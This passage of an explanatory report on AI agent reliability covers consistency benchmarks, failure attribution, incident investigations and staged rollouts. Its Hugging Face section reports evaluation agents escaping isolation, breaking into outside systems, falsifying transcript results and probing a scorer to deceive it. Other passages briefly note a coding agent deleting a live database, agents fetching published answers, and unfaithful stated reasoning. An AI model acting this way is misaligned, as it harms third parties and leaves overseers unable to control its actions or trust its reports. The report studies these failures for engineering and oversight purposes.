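- They altered the format of tools and data, so that 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM and "flight_number" became "flightNumber".
- They injected faults such as timeouts into tool calls, with a probability of 0.2 per call.

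After each task the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They also used GPT-4o to check the run records for broken rules, such as a wrong refund or a skipped identity check.

The researchers sorted their measures into four dimensions taken from safety-critical engineering. Consistency is repeatable behaviour under the same conditions, and robustness is stable performance when conditions change. Predictability is how well an agent's reported confidence matches its results, and safety covers how often it breaks rules and how serious the consequences are. The scores below come from the team's online dashboard, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the best score is always 1.

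| Dimension | Measure | Calculation | Range across 15 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p_t − 1)² | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Types of action | Similarity of the mix of actions in two runs | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Similarity of the sequence of actions in two runs | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and similar quantities | 0.68–0.81 |
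| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Tool formats | Accuracy with new formats ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Rewording | Accuracy with reworded requests ÷ normal accuracy, at most 1 | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − average gap between confidence and success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Share of success–failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence | 0.54–0.75 |
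| Predictability | Brier score | 1 − average of (confidence − outcome)² | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Severity | 1 − average severity where the agent broke a rule | 0.39–0.88 |

Calibration and discrimination can differ widely. An agent that reports 80% confidence after every task and succeeds 80% of the time has perfect calibration, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which results to check.

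The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Safety is scored separately, so that a good average can't hide a rare disaster. The safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the average severity of violations.

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured reliability in the classical sense, which is the probability that a system will work for a stated period. An overall score of 0.89 therefore does not mean that an agent has an 89% chance of doing so. Engineers have not yet agreed on what counts as a failure for an AI agent, which tasks it will face, or which operating conditions a reliability claim should cover.

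### What improved in two years

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over 24 months in which accuracy rose rapidly. Three of the tracker's pages illustrate the change on τ-bench: *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| Score on τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
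|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Accuracy almost quadrupled between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, while outcome consistency rose by only 0.07. Claude 3 Haiku scores well on consistency because it usually fails the same tasks every time. Its accuracy is exactly as far below 50% as GPT-5.5's is above it, so an agent with the same chance of success on every task would have the same outcome consistency at either model's accuracy, about 0.48 over five runs. Both models score well above that, so they are more like an agent that gets the same result each time it repeats a task. With 26 tasks, a difference of a few hundredths between models could easily be chance.

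Outcome consistency is also higher than the researchers first reported. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's *New Paper*, a blog post about an early draft, gave a range of 30% to 75%. Readers then found a mistake in the draft's formula, which scored a task zero unless all five runs agreed. The corrected range is 0.55 to 0.87, but some of that agreement is due to chance, and removing it would give about 0.44 to 0.84.

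Calibration and compliance improved much more. Claude 3 Haiku broke a rule on 64% of τ-bench tasks and GPT-5.5 on about 6%. Nearly two-thirds of GPT-5.5's gain over GPT-5.2 in overall reliability comes from the Brier score, but higher accuracy could account for much of that. If an agent always reported 95% confidence, its Brier score would rise from 0.64 to 0.81 as its accuracy rose from 60.3% to 79.5%, even if it got no better at recognising its mistakes. The rise in discrimination from 0.57 to 0.72 is better evidence that it did, because constant overconfidence can't produce it. Even so, Rabanser and colleagues found that on τ-bench only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 gave confidence ratings even modestly useful for choosing which results to accept.

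Overall reliability on GAIA has hardly improved. According to Princeton's tracker, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are more accurate there than their predecessors but no more reliable. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes consistent behaviour easier, whereas an agent searching the web can go wrong in many more ways. They found that agents tend to choose the same types of action from run to run but in a different order. They also found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, which they attribute to larger models having more ways to solve a task.

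Rewording a question still causes problems for agents, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading can lead the agent to run a different search. The test is imperfect because rewording can also change the task. For example, one original question is about the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, but a sample rewording names Paris directly, which gives away part of the answer.

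Rabanser and colleagues describe most safety violations as low to moderate in severity, but ten of the 15 agents on the tracker have severity scores of 0.50 or less, which means that their violations averaged medium severity or worse. "Medium" here covers most of the range labelled "high" in GPT-4o's instructions, including the exposure of personal data. GPT-4o is also older than most of the models it judged, and the researchers acknowledge that using an AI model as a judge raises its own reliability questions.

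### How hard the tool-fault test was

Most agents tolerated tool faults well, but the test was milder than its fault probability of 0.2 suggests. In the published pseudocode, the software around each tool makes up to three recovery attempts before the agent sees an error. These succeed with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%, so all three fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.105. The agent sees a fault in about 0.2 × 0.105 = 2.1% of calls. In a task with ten calls, about 81% of runs would contain no visible fault.

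Nine in ten of the injected faults were also explicit errors, such as a timeout or a refused connection. The rest returned incomplete, garbled or empty data, which is harder to recognise as a fault. If an empty reply leads a billing agent to conclude that a customer has no account, that mistake can affect every later step. The good scores are therefore evidence that agents with automatic retries can cope with brief outages, but weak evidence that they can handle bad data.

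*ReliabilityBench* (2026) measures reliability as a function R(k, ε, λ) of the number k of repeated runs, the strength ε of changes to the task and the level λ of tool failures, so its design could test combinations of problems. An agent might cope with a misspelt request or a timeout on its own, but fail when both happen in the same run. Rabanser and colleagues test these conditions separately, so their scores can't reveal such a failure.

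### Why results vary at temperature zero

A language model writes text in small pieces, each a word or part of one. At every step it scores each possible next piece, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly the software chooses among them. At temperature zero the software always takes the highest-scoring piece, so the same request should produce the same text. Rabanser and colleagues used temperature zero wherever the models supported it, but results still varied between runs.

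One reason is rounding, which also causes problems for verifiers. It makes a sum depend slightly on the order of the additions. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size can change that order. Rabanser and colleagues cite an analysis by He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025), which found that results depend on how requests are batched. When two possible next pieces of text have almost equal scores, a change in the last digit can reverse their ranking, and all the text that follows may then be different. An agent might call a different tool or pay a different refund because more people were using the server.

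The remedy is to add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. This is slower, because the software can no longer use the fastest method for each batch. It also requires control of the server, which an operator who rents a model over the internet usually doesn't have.

With repeatable output, engineers could replay a failed run, change one input and see whether the failure remained. That would help them find the cause, including [the step at which the run went wrong]. But repeatable output can still be wrong, as with the pump controller with the undersized variable, which gives the same wrong reading every time the water passes 3.28 metres. Repeatability also applies only to identical inputs, and two customers with the same problem rarely describe it in the same words.

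Rounding can't explain all the variation in the experiments. Six of the 15 entries are reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Users can't set the temperature of these models, so the models ran at their providers' default settings, which may include random choices. Web pages can also change between runs on GAIA, and the simulated customer in τ-bench may phrase a reply differently. An operator would experience all of this as inconsistency, but the scores don't show how much of it comes from the model. Agents that need a higher temperature for their best accuracy may also be less consistent than these results suggest.

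### How far the results apply

The two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and neither involves industrial equipment. For each benchmark, Rabanser and colleagues used only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Another scaffold might produce quite different scores.

The team's audit showed how much the scaffold matters. According to the tracker, agents on GAIA had failed every task that involved an Excel spreadsheet because a software component was missing. Those failures were perfectly consistent but unrelated to the model. Agents could also get answers from a file they could access, and many had gone directly to websites that published the answers. The researchers fixed these faults for the final version of the study, but an unnoticed fault of either kind would have made an agent look more consistent than it was.

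Rabanser and colleagues argue that their measures could have given early warning of real failures, such as one in 2025 in which a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database. They did not test that agent, so their argument relies on hindsight.

### Whether greater capability would solve the problem

Rabanser and colleagues argue that two agents with the same accuracy can still fail in very different ways. They accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, which could be a reason to focus only on making agents more capable, but they note that current agents are far from perfect accuracy. In *New Paper*, they estimate that high-stakes autonomous work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before the pattern of failures stopped mattering. For a utility with 1,000 requests a day, that means between one failure a day and one every 100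 days.

Benchmarks of this size can't show that an agent has reached that level. By the bound for failure-free testing, demonstrating 99.9% accuracy takes about 3,000 successful runs in a row, and demonstrating 99.999% takes about 300,000. Five perfect runs on each GAIA task would give only 825 successful runs, and repeated runs of one task provide little evidence about other tasks.

Rabanser and colleagues note that if reliability kept rising in a straight line, agents would reach 100% in about three years. They expect slower progress because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. On τ-bench, reliability rose along with accuracy, which gives the objection some support. The GAIA results count against it.

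A later test also suggests that a more capable model can be worse at some tasks. Toloka, a company that sells AI training data and evaluations, reports in *GPT 5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* that two versions of GPT-5.6 beat GPT-5.5 on most public agent benchmarks but scored 4 to 9 points lower on Toloka's own tasks. Toloka reviewed 153 workflows whose results had changed strongly. In two-thirds of the regressions, the agent wrote a wrong value to a record or took an unnecessary action, such as opening a duplicate case after completing the task correctly. This is one company's study of its own tasks, and it measures success rather than agreement between runs. But the unnecessary actions matter to operators, who have to find and undo them even when the agent has done what the customer asked.

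## Experiments and investigations on finding the cause of an AI failure

An operator can close a duplicate case that an agent has opened, but has to know why the agent opened it to prevent another. Engineers usually find out through root cause analysis. They reproduce the failure, isolate the part of the system where it starts, change one thing there and confirm that the failure is gone. With the pump controller, they would fill a test tank past 3.28 metres and watch it overflow. They would then feed the controller a simulated level signal to rule out the sensor, enlarge the variable and fill the tank again. If the pump stops, and the tank overflows again when they restore the old variable, they have found the cause.

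### Where the procedure breaks down

Reproducing an intermittent failure takes many attempts. If it affects a share p of requests, the chance of seeing it at least once in n requests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a failure that affects 0.8% of requests, engineers need about 373 requests for a 95% chance of seeing it. After a repair, they need about as many again without a failure to show that the failure rate has fallen, based on the bound for failure-free testing. Both figures assume that the test conditions match the original ones, which is hard to arrange when a model's output can depend on server load.

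To isolate the fault, engineers need the system as it was when it failed and a record of what it did. But the provider may have withdrawn that version of the model, and the logs may have gaps.

Changing only one thing in an agent's run is difficult because a different action at step four can alter every later step. If an engineer corrects step four of a failed run and lets the agent continue, an agent that behaves inconsistently may well succeed even if the original action was harmless. The engineer therefore has to continue the run many times with each action and compare the success rates. The action mattered if the agent succeeds 30% of the time with the original and 90% with the correction, but not if it succeeds about 80% of the time with both.

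Engineers can use an agent's explanation of its own failure as a hypothesis, but they still have to test it. A language model produces an explanation in the same way as any other text, and the explanation need not match the calculation that led to the action. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), a study of agents that investigate faults, reports a 13.2% prevalence of stated reasoning that contradicts the agent's actions. That figure leaves out false explanations that happen to fit the actions.

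### Naming the agent and the step

Some AI systems divide a task among several agents, for example one that plans, one that browses the web and one that reads files. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) tests whether a language model can read the log of a failed task and name the agent and the step responsible. Its dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems on real-world questions from GAIA and a similar benchmark.

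Zhang and colleagues call a mistake decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If Z(τ) is 1 when run τ fails and 0 when it succeeds, a mistake by agent i at step t is decisive when

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ^(i,t)) = 0,

where τ^(i,t) is the same run with that action corrected and the later actions adjusted to follow from it. If a run has several decisive mistakes, the earliest one counts as the cause. This is a convenient rule for scoring, but an operator may need to repair the others too.

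Three experts found the decisive mistakes by reading the logs and, where necessary, visiting the websites that an agent had used. This took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own answers. They disagreed about some of these and settled the disagreements through discussion. Some answers that the dataset marks as wrong may therefore be defensible.

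In the main experiments, GPT-4o either read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly picked which half of the log contained the mistake. The table gives the average accuracy over short and long logs, with and without the correct answer to the original task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
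| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The best method for finding the step that caused the failure was only slightly better than guessing. But when it wasn't given the correct answer to the task, which an operator often lacks, it did worse than guessing on the shorter logs, finding the right step in 15.3% of them compared with 19.1% for guessing. In the longest logs, of 93 to 130 steps, all three methods almost never found the right step. The reasoning models OpenAI o1 and DeepSeek R1 did not do consistently better.

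The methods were more useful for analyzing many failures together. In one mature system, all three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of decisive mistakes. A developer could use that result to decide which agent to improve, but an operator couldn't use it to find out what had gone wrong in a particular case.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. However, *DCFA* (2026), which proposes another attribution method, still describes a critical research gap in understanding why and how agent systems go off course.

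### Classifying failures

Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied why multi-agent systems fail. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), they annotated more than 1,600 records of runs from seven software frameworks and identified 14 kinds of failure. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that, in an analysis of more than 200 records, 42% of failures were specification problems, 37% were misalignment between agents, and 21% were failures to check the work. Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models would not be enough, because a badly organised group of capable agents can still fail.

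Classifying a failure does not by itself identify its cause. For example, an agent may show "step repetition", one of the 14 kinds, because it has lost its record of earlier work, because a tool returned an empty reply, or because its instructions lacked a stopping condition. Each cause needs a different repair. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that practitioners can't use the classification to predict from a system's design which failures it will have.

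*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a newer classification, allows several labels per failure because causes often interact. It covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer, so it doesn't measure how often agents ignore one another's messages in successful runs. If they do so just as often, ignored messages may not explain the failures.

Interpretability research tries to explain a model's output from the numbers inside the model. It would have helped little in the first investigation below, because the faults were in the software that ran the model and the weights were intact. In the second, investigators relied mainly on the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, which is easier to read than a model's internal numbers but may be incomplete or false.

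### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's language model Claude began complaining that its answers had worsened. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the decline to three faults.

| Fault | Began | Effect | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers configured for much longer texts | 5 August | Worse answers, often repeatedly for the same user | Fix from 4 September, complete by 18 September |
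| A wrong setting on some servers | 25 August | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | Reversed on 2 September |
| New code exposed a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips | 25 or 26 August (Anthropic gives both dates) | Wrong choices of words, on some requests and not others | Reversed on 4 September for one model and 12 September for another |

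The routing fault at first affected about 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the fault much more common, and in the peak hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests to that model. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server, while many others noticed nothing.

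For about a week, all three faults were active at once. Each caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation. An engineer who repaired one fault would have seen some complaints stop and others continue, and could easily have concluded that the repair had failed.

An earlier repair had also hidden the compiler fault. In December 2024, engineers noticed that Claude sometimes dropped the most probable next piece of text, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to calculations that used two different levels of numerical precision. They corrected this and removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the root cause. But the workaround had also been masking a fault in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable pieces of text. Without the workaround, that method sometimes returned completely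 wrong results. The fault came and went depending on which operations ran before or after it, and even on whether debugging tools were on. The engineers had confirmed what caused the December problem, but they had not confirmed that it was the only problem the workaround prevented.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The first fault would also have been hard to detect while it affected few requests. Suppose an evaluation has 1,000 questions, Claude normally gets 80% right, and misrouting cuts this to 40%. If 0.8% of the questions are misrouted, the expected score falls by 0.32 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves it by about 1.3 points. Engineers would need about 62,500 questions for the fall to equal twice the typical chance variation. If 16% were misrouted, the score would fall by 6.4 points, which is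 easy to see, but only if the evaluation used the affected servers while misrouting was at that level. Anthropic has since said it will run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

Users are often the first to notice AI failures. *Evaluation Blindness* finds that 53% of 36 publicly documented AI incidents were silent, meaning that they were discovered through complaints, audits or manual reviews instead of alerts. The incidents come from sources such as court records and published postmortems, so the share may differ for AI systems in general.

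Anthropic opened an investigation in late August, after complaints grew more frequent and persistent. On 12 September, 38 days after the first fault appeared, it announced on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified the root causes. Privacy rules had slowed the work by limiting which conversations engineers could read. The engineers also had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes, and did not immediately connect the surge of 29 August with that day's routing change. They never reproduced the compiler fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there anyway. Like the FAA's precautions after the ground stop, this made sense because the change was easy to undo.

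### Tracing the intrusion at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that AI agents had broken into its systems. Four days later, OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own. They had been running in a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several earlier warnings. In late May an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through a software server, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff told them they didn't need to stop it. The server failed on 4 July, and responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt it, blocked the known weaknesses and let the evaluations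 resume on 7 July.

The next day, agents reached the internet by another route. OpenAI had repaired the server without dealing with the agents' tendency to look for a way out. OpenAI concedes in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the significance of the messages, and that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

The discovery then went as follows:

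- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, which had ended three days earlier.
- **17 July:** OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July.
- **19 July:** An alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI led responders to ExploitGym, but they had no reason yet to connect it with Hugging Face.
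- **20 July:** Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel them and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server and the same outside account in its own investigation.
- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed its role publicly.

OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the source of the attack by comparing their records. Hugging Face then reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from its own logs and those of an outside system the agents had used, according to an extract in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face revised its public account as it learned more. It published a detailed reconstruction on 27 July and corrected its statements about third parties on 30 July,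 according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

### What the logs could establish

OpenAI also invited outside investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days of work at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. They concluded from these that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

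To find out how complete the records were, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They estimated that the records covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts did not record when individual actions took place, so the investigators reconstructed approximate times. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained results that agents had deliberately falsified. All the falsifications the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but they may have missed subtler ones.

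OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Since transcripts were falsified, this can be true only if the graders and monitors use records other than those transcripts.

The two reports also differ on the agents' motive. OpenAI describes the intrusion as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could deceive it. Many believed that their tasks were impossible, so a legitimate solution would have been no use to them. The motive affects the remedy, because hiding the solutions would not stop an agent that wanted to fool the scorer.

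Both reports treat impossible tasks as part of the cause. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This is strong evidence that hard or impossible tasks led agents to the board, but it doesn't explain why they were willing to break the rules. OpenAI thinks they were willing because training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. It found examples in training records, and such probing became more frequent over the course of one training run.

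OpenAI also tested models with the instructions and surrounding software that its customers use, and their tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym fell more than a hundredfold. Because this experiment changed both the instructions and the software, it doesn't separate their effects, and it doesn't test the explanation about training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators testing that explanation should be able to run the models involved, search the training data and, ideally, train versions without particular parts of that data to see whether the behaviour changes.

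Wijk and colleagues could not run the main model because OpenAI had shut it down for safety and placed its weights in restricted storage. This was a sensible way to contain the danger, but it prevented them from reproducing the failure.

The investigators also had far too much material to read themselves, so they used about $400,000 worth of computing to have GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, analyse it. The model made errors that went unnoticed for some time, often accepted the point of view of the agents it was studying, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. It had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators say they might not have noticed if it had lied to them. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that Greenblatt had no strong reason to suspect sabotage this time, but expects that to change with future models.

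### Records that have to exist beforehand

In the experiments and both investigations, finding roughly where a failure began was easier than explaining it. In the experiments, GPT-4o named the right agent far more often than the right step. Anthropic reversed a change on Sonnet 4 without reproducing the fault there. OpenAI identified its agents within a day of the July alert but still has no controlled test of why they behaved that way. Although engineers can repeat a test after a failure, they can't recover details that nobody recorded at the time.

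| Record to keep | Why investigators need it |
|---|---|
| The model version, software version and settings behind each answer | To compare failures before and after a change, and to run the same system again |
| A dated list of every change, including routine ones | To match complaints to changes, which Anthropic had no clear way to do |
| The server that handled each request | To see whether failures are concentrated on particular machines |
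| The full input, output and any random settings | To replay a failed request |
| Each agent action and its result, with the exact time | To establish the order of events without having to reconstruct it |
| A second copy of these logs that agents can't alter | To detect falsified entries |
| Old model versions, with a secure place to run them | To reproduce a failure after taking the model out of service |
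| Account names and server addresses used in contact with other organisations | To connect two investigations of the same event |

An operator that rents a model can keep only some of these records itself and needs the provider's agreement to keep the rest. Full records also conflict with privacy, especially in a hospital, where the input may be a patient's history. One compromise is to keep the technical details of every request but open the conversation only when a user reports a problem. Anthropic had similar restrictions, which protected users but made the faults harder to reproduce. If no user noticed a failure, investigators would have only the technical details.

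## Staged release and rollback

Many failures follow a recent change. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018), a template that Google publishes, attributes roughly 70% of outages to changes. An operator can therefore often end a failure by rolling back to the previous version, without knowing what was wrong with the new one. Rollback works best with staged release, in which a new version goes to a small share of users or machines first and reaches the rest only if it works well.

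### The steps of a release

Suppose a water utility has a new version of the AI agent that handles customers' billing requests. A cautious release has six steps:

1. Engineers test the new version offline, on stored requests with known answers.
2. In shadow running, the new version receives copies of real requests, but the utility uses only the old version's answers.
3. The utility sends a small share of real requests, perhaps 1%, to the new version. Engineers call this part of the service the canary, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas.
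4. Engineers compare the canary with the old version over the same period.
5. If the canary does no worse, they raise its share, for example to 10%, then 50%, then everyone.
6. If it does worse at any point, they return its users to the old version.

Shadow running can reveal faults that offline tests miss, because real requests arrive in odd forms and at awkward times. In an experiment on agents that control physical machines, *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) credits shadow running with 40% of the faults detected in new versions, although its itemised counts (48 from isolated tests and 25 from shadow running) give a share of about a third. Isolated tests never revealed faults in how the agents retried failed actions, because those faults appeared only with live timing.

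Shadow running is less informative when an agent's actions affect what happens next. If the shadow agent decides to refund a customer and the old agent doesn't, the customer's next message is a reply to the old agent, and from then on the shadow agent is following a conversation it would not have had. The utility also has to block the shadow agent's access to payments, or some customers will get two refunds.

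Engineers have to count failures separately for each version. Google's *Canarying Releases* gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of its requests. If that version receives 5% of the traffic, the failure rate of the whole service rises by only one percentage point, which may look like ordinary variation. Google also warns against replacing the whole system and comparing its performance before and after, because users behave differently on Mondays than at weekends.

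Comparing two versions can't show that either is good. *Canary Analysis Service*, a 2018 article on Google's tool for judging canaries, explains that the tool tests whether the canary is meaningfully worse, not whether the service is healthy. If a new tariff confuses both versions of the billing agent equally, the new version passes. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) adds that the data may shift during the comparison and that the same shift may have corrupted the new version.

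### Stopping rules and error budgets

A stopping rule states in advance which results will end a trial. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends such rules for language models that influence what users do. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) suggests trying a change to a model's instructions on 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours and rolling back at once if quality or user satisfaction drops.

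Any performance measure sometimes drops by chance. If engineers check the accumulating data ten times, with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time on a single check, they will stop about 19% of harmless releases.

Sequential tests let engineers check a release repeatedly. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) uses a version of the sequential probability ratio test. In the basic test, engineers choose an acceptable failure rate, p₀, and an unacceptable one, p₁. Each failure adds ln(p₁/p₀) to a running score, and each success adds ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)), which is negative. To keep the risk of rolling back an acceptable release, or of widening an unacceptable one, at about 5% each, they roll back when the score reaches ln(19), or 2.94, and widen the release when it falls to −2.94.

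If p₀ is 1% and p₁ is 2%, a failure adds 0.69 and a success subtracts about 0.01. Five failures in the first 50 requests would stop the release, and about 290 successes in a row would widen it. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) extends the idea to whole distributions, such as that of response times, and adds a rule for ending a trial once any remaining difference is too small to matter.

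An error budget is the amount of failure that an operator will accept over a period. A service with an availability target of 99.9% can be down for 43.2 minutes in 30 days. If the operator counts failed requests instead, the same target allows 1,000 failures per million requests. Under Thurgood's policy, a team that has exceeded its budget over the past four weeks stops all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes until the service is back within its target.

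A version that fails every request would use up the budget in 43.2 minutes if it received all the traffic, or in 14.4 hours if it received 5%.

Unexplained downtime counts against the budget like any other downtime, so the freeze doesn't depend on a diagnosis. But the cause determines what the team does next. Under Thurgood's policy, a team must work on reliability if its own code caused it to exceed the budget, but may continue with new features if a company-wide network problem was responsible. A team that can't explain its outage doesn't know which rule applies. Like an availability record, the budget also leaves out wrong answers that nobody recognises.

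### What a small release can detect

A fault that affects a share p of requests has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of appearing at least once in n requests. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to a new version, called the canary. A fault that affects one request in 100,000 has about a 9.5% chance of appearing in the canary's 10,000 requests that day. Reaching a 95% chance would take about 300,000 requests, or 30 days. After a full release, the same fault would occur about ten times a day.

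Small releases are better for finding large faults than subtle ones. According to Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?*, a 1% canary release can reveal a fivefold increase in crashes or an extra delay of 200 milliseconds, but it is too small to measure subtle changes.

Quality faults take more requests to detect than crashes, because software can record a crash automatically but somebody has to recognise a wrong answer. If a fault affects each request with probability p, and each failure is recognised with probability d, the chance of finding the fault in n requests is 1 − (1 − dp)ⁿ. Suppose a fault produces a wrong answer in one of every 100,000 requests, and only one in 50 customers who receive a wrong answer complains. The chance of a complaint in 10,000 requests is then 0.2%, and a 95% chance would require about 15 million requests.

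Complaints about correct answers make detection harder still. Suppose the old version fails on 2% of requests and the new one on 3%. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates, a and b, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each version needs about

n = 7.85 × [a(1 − a) + b(1 − b)] / (b − a)²

requests. If the failures are crashes, n is about 3,800. Now suppose they are wrong answers, and customers click "thumbs down" on 10% of wrong answers and 1% of correct ones. The thumbs-down rates are 1.18% and 1.27%, so n is about 235,000, roughly 60 times as many. If reviewers could recognise every wrong answer, 3,800 requests per version would again be enough, but they would have to check 7,600 answers.

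### CrowdStrike's update of July 2024

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs in the core of the Windows operating system. On 19 July 2024 it distributed a settings file specifying which suspicious behaviour the software should look for. The update crashed millions of Windows devices, according to The Hacker News (2024). CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) dates the release to 04:09 UTC and the withdrawal to 05:27, 78 minutes later.

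CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch in ordinary software, not to the AI models in its product. The settings could refer to 21 inputs, but the program that read them received only 20. In earlier tests and files, the 21st setting was a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never tried to read the missing input. The new file contained a setting that required that input, which made the program read past the end of its data and crash Windows. The tool that checked the file was built on the assumption that the program would receive 21 inputs, so the file passed.

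CrowdStrike already staged new versions of its main software, starting with its own machines and then early adopters, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. It did not stage the settings files, relying instead on a stress test in March, the checking tool and four earlier files of the same type that had worked. None of those four files had required the 21st input, so their success was no evidence about this fault.

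A staged release would have caught this fault. It affected Windows machines in general and crashed them the next time the software applied the new settings, so a trial on 100 machines would probably have revealed it within minutes.

Rollback was less effective. Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but a machine that crashes every time it starts can't readily download a correction. On 29 July, ten days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were online.

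CrowdStrike has since corrected the number of inputs, added a check before the program reads them and started testing every field. It also releases settings files to successively larger groups and waits after each step. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can choose separate schedules for test machines and critical systems, or stay on a particular settings version. The software can also detect repeated crashes and switch the machine to a safe mode, which addresses the weakness in the rollback.

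### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

When OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, it took several of the precautions that CrowdStrike had lacked. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), offline tests generally looked good, and a small number of users in a trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because of the trial results.

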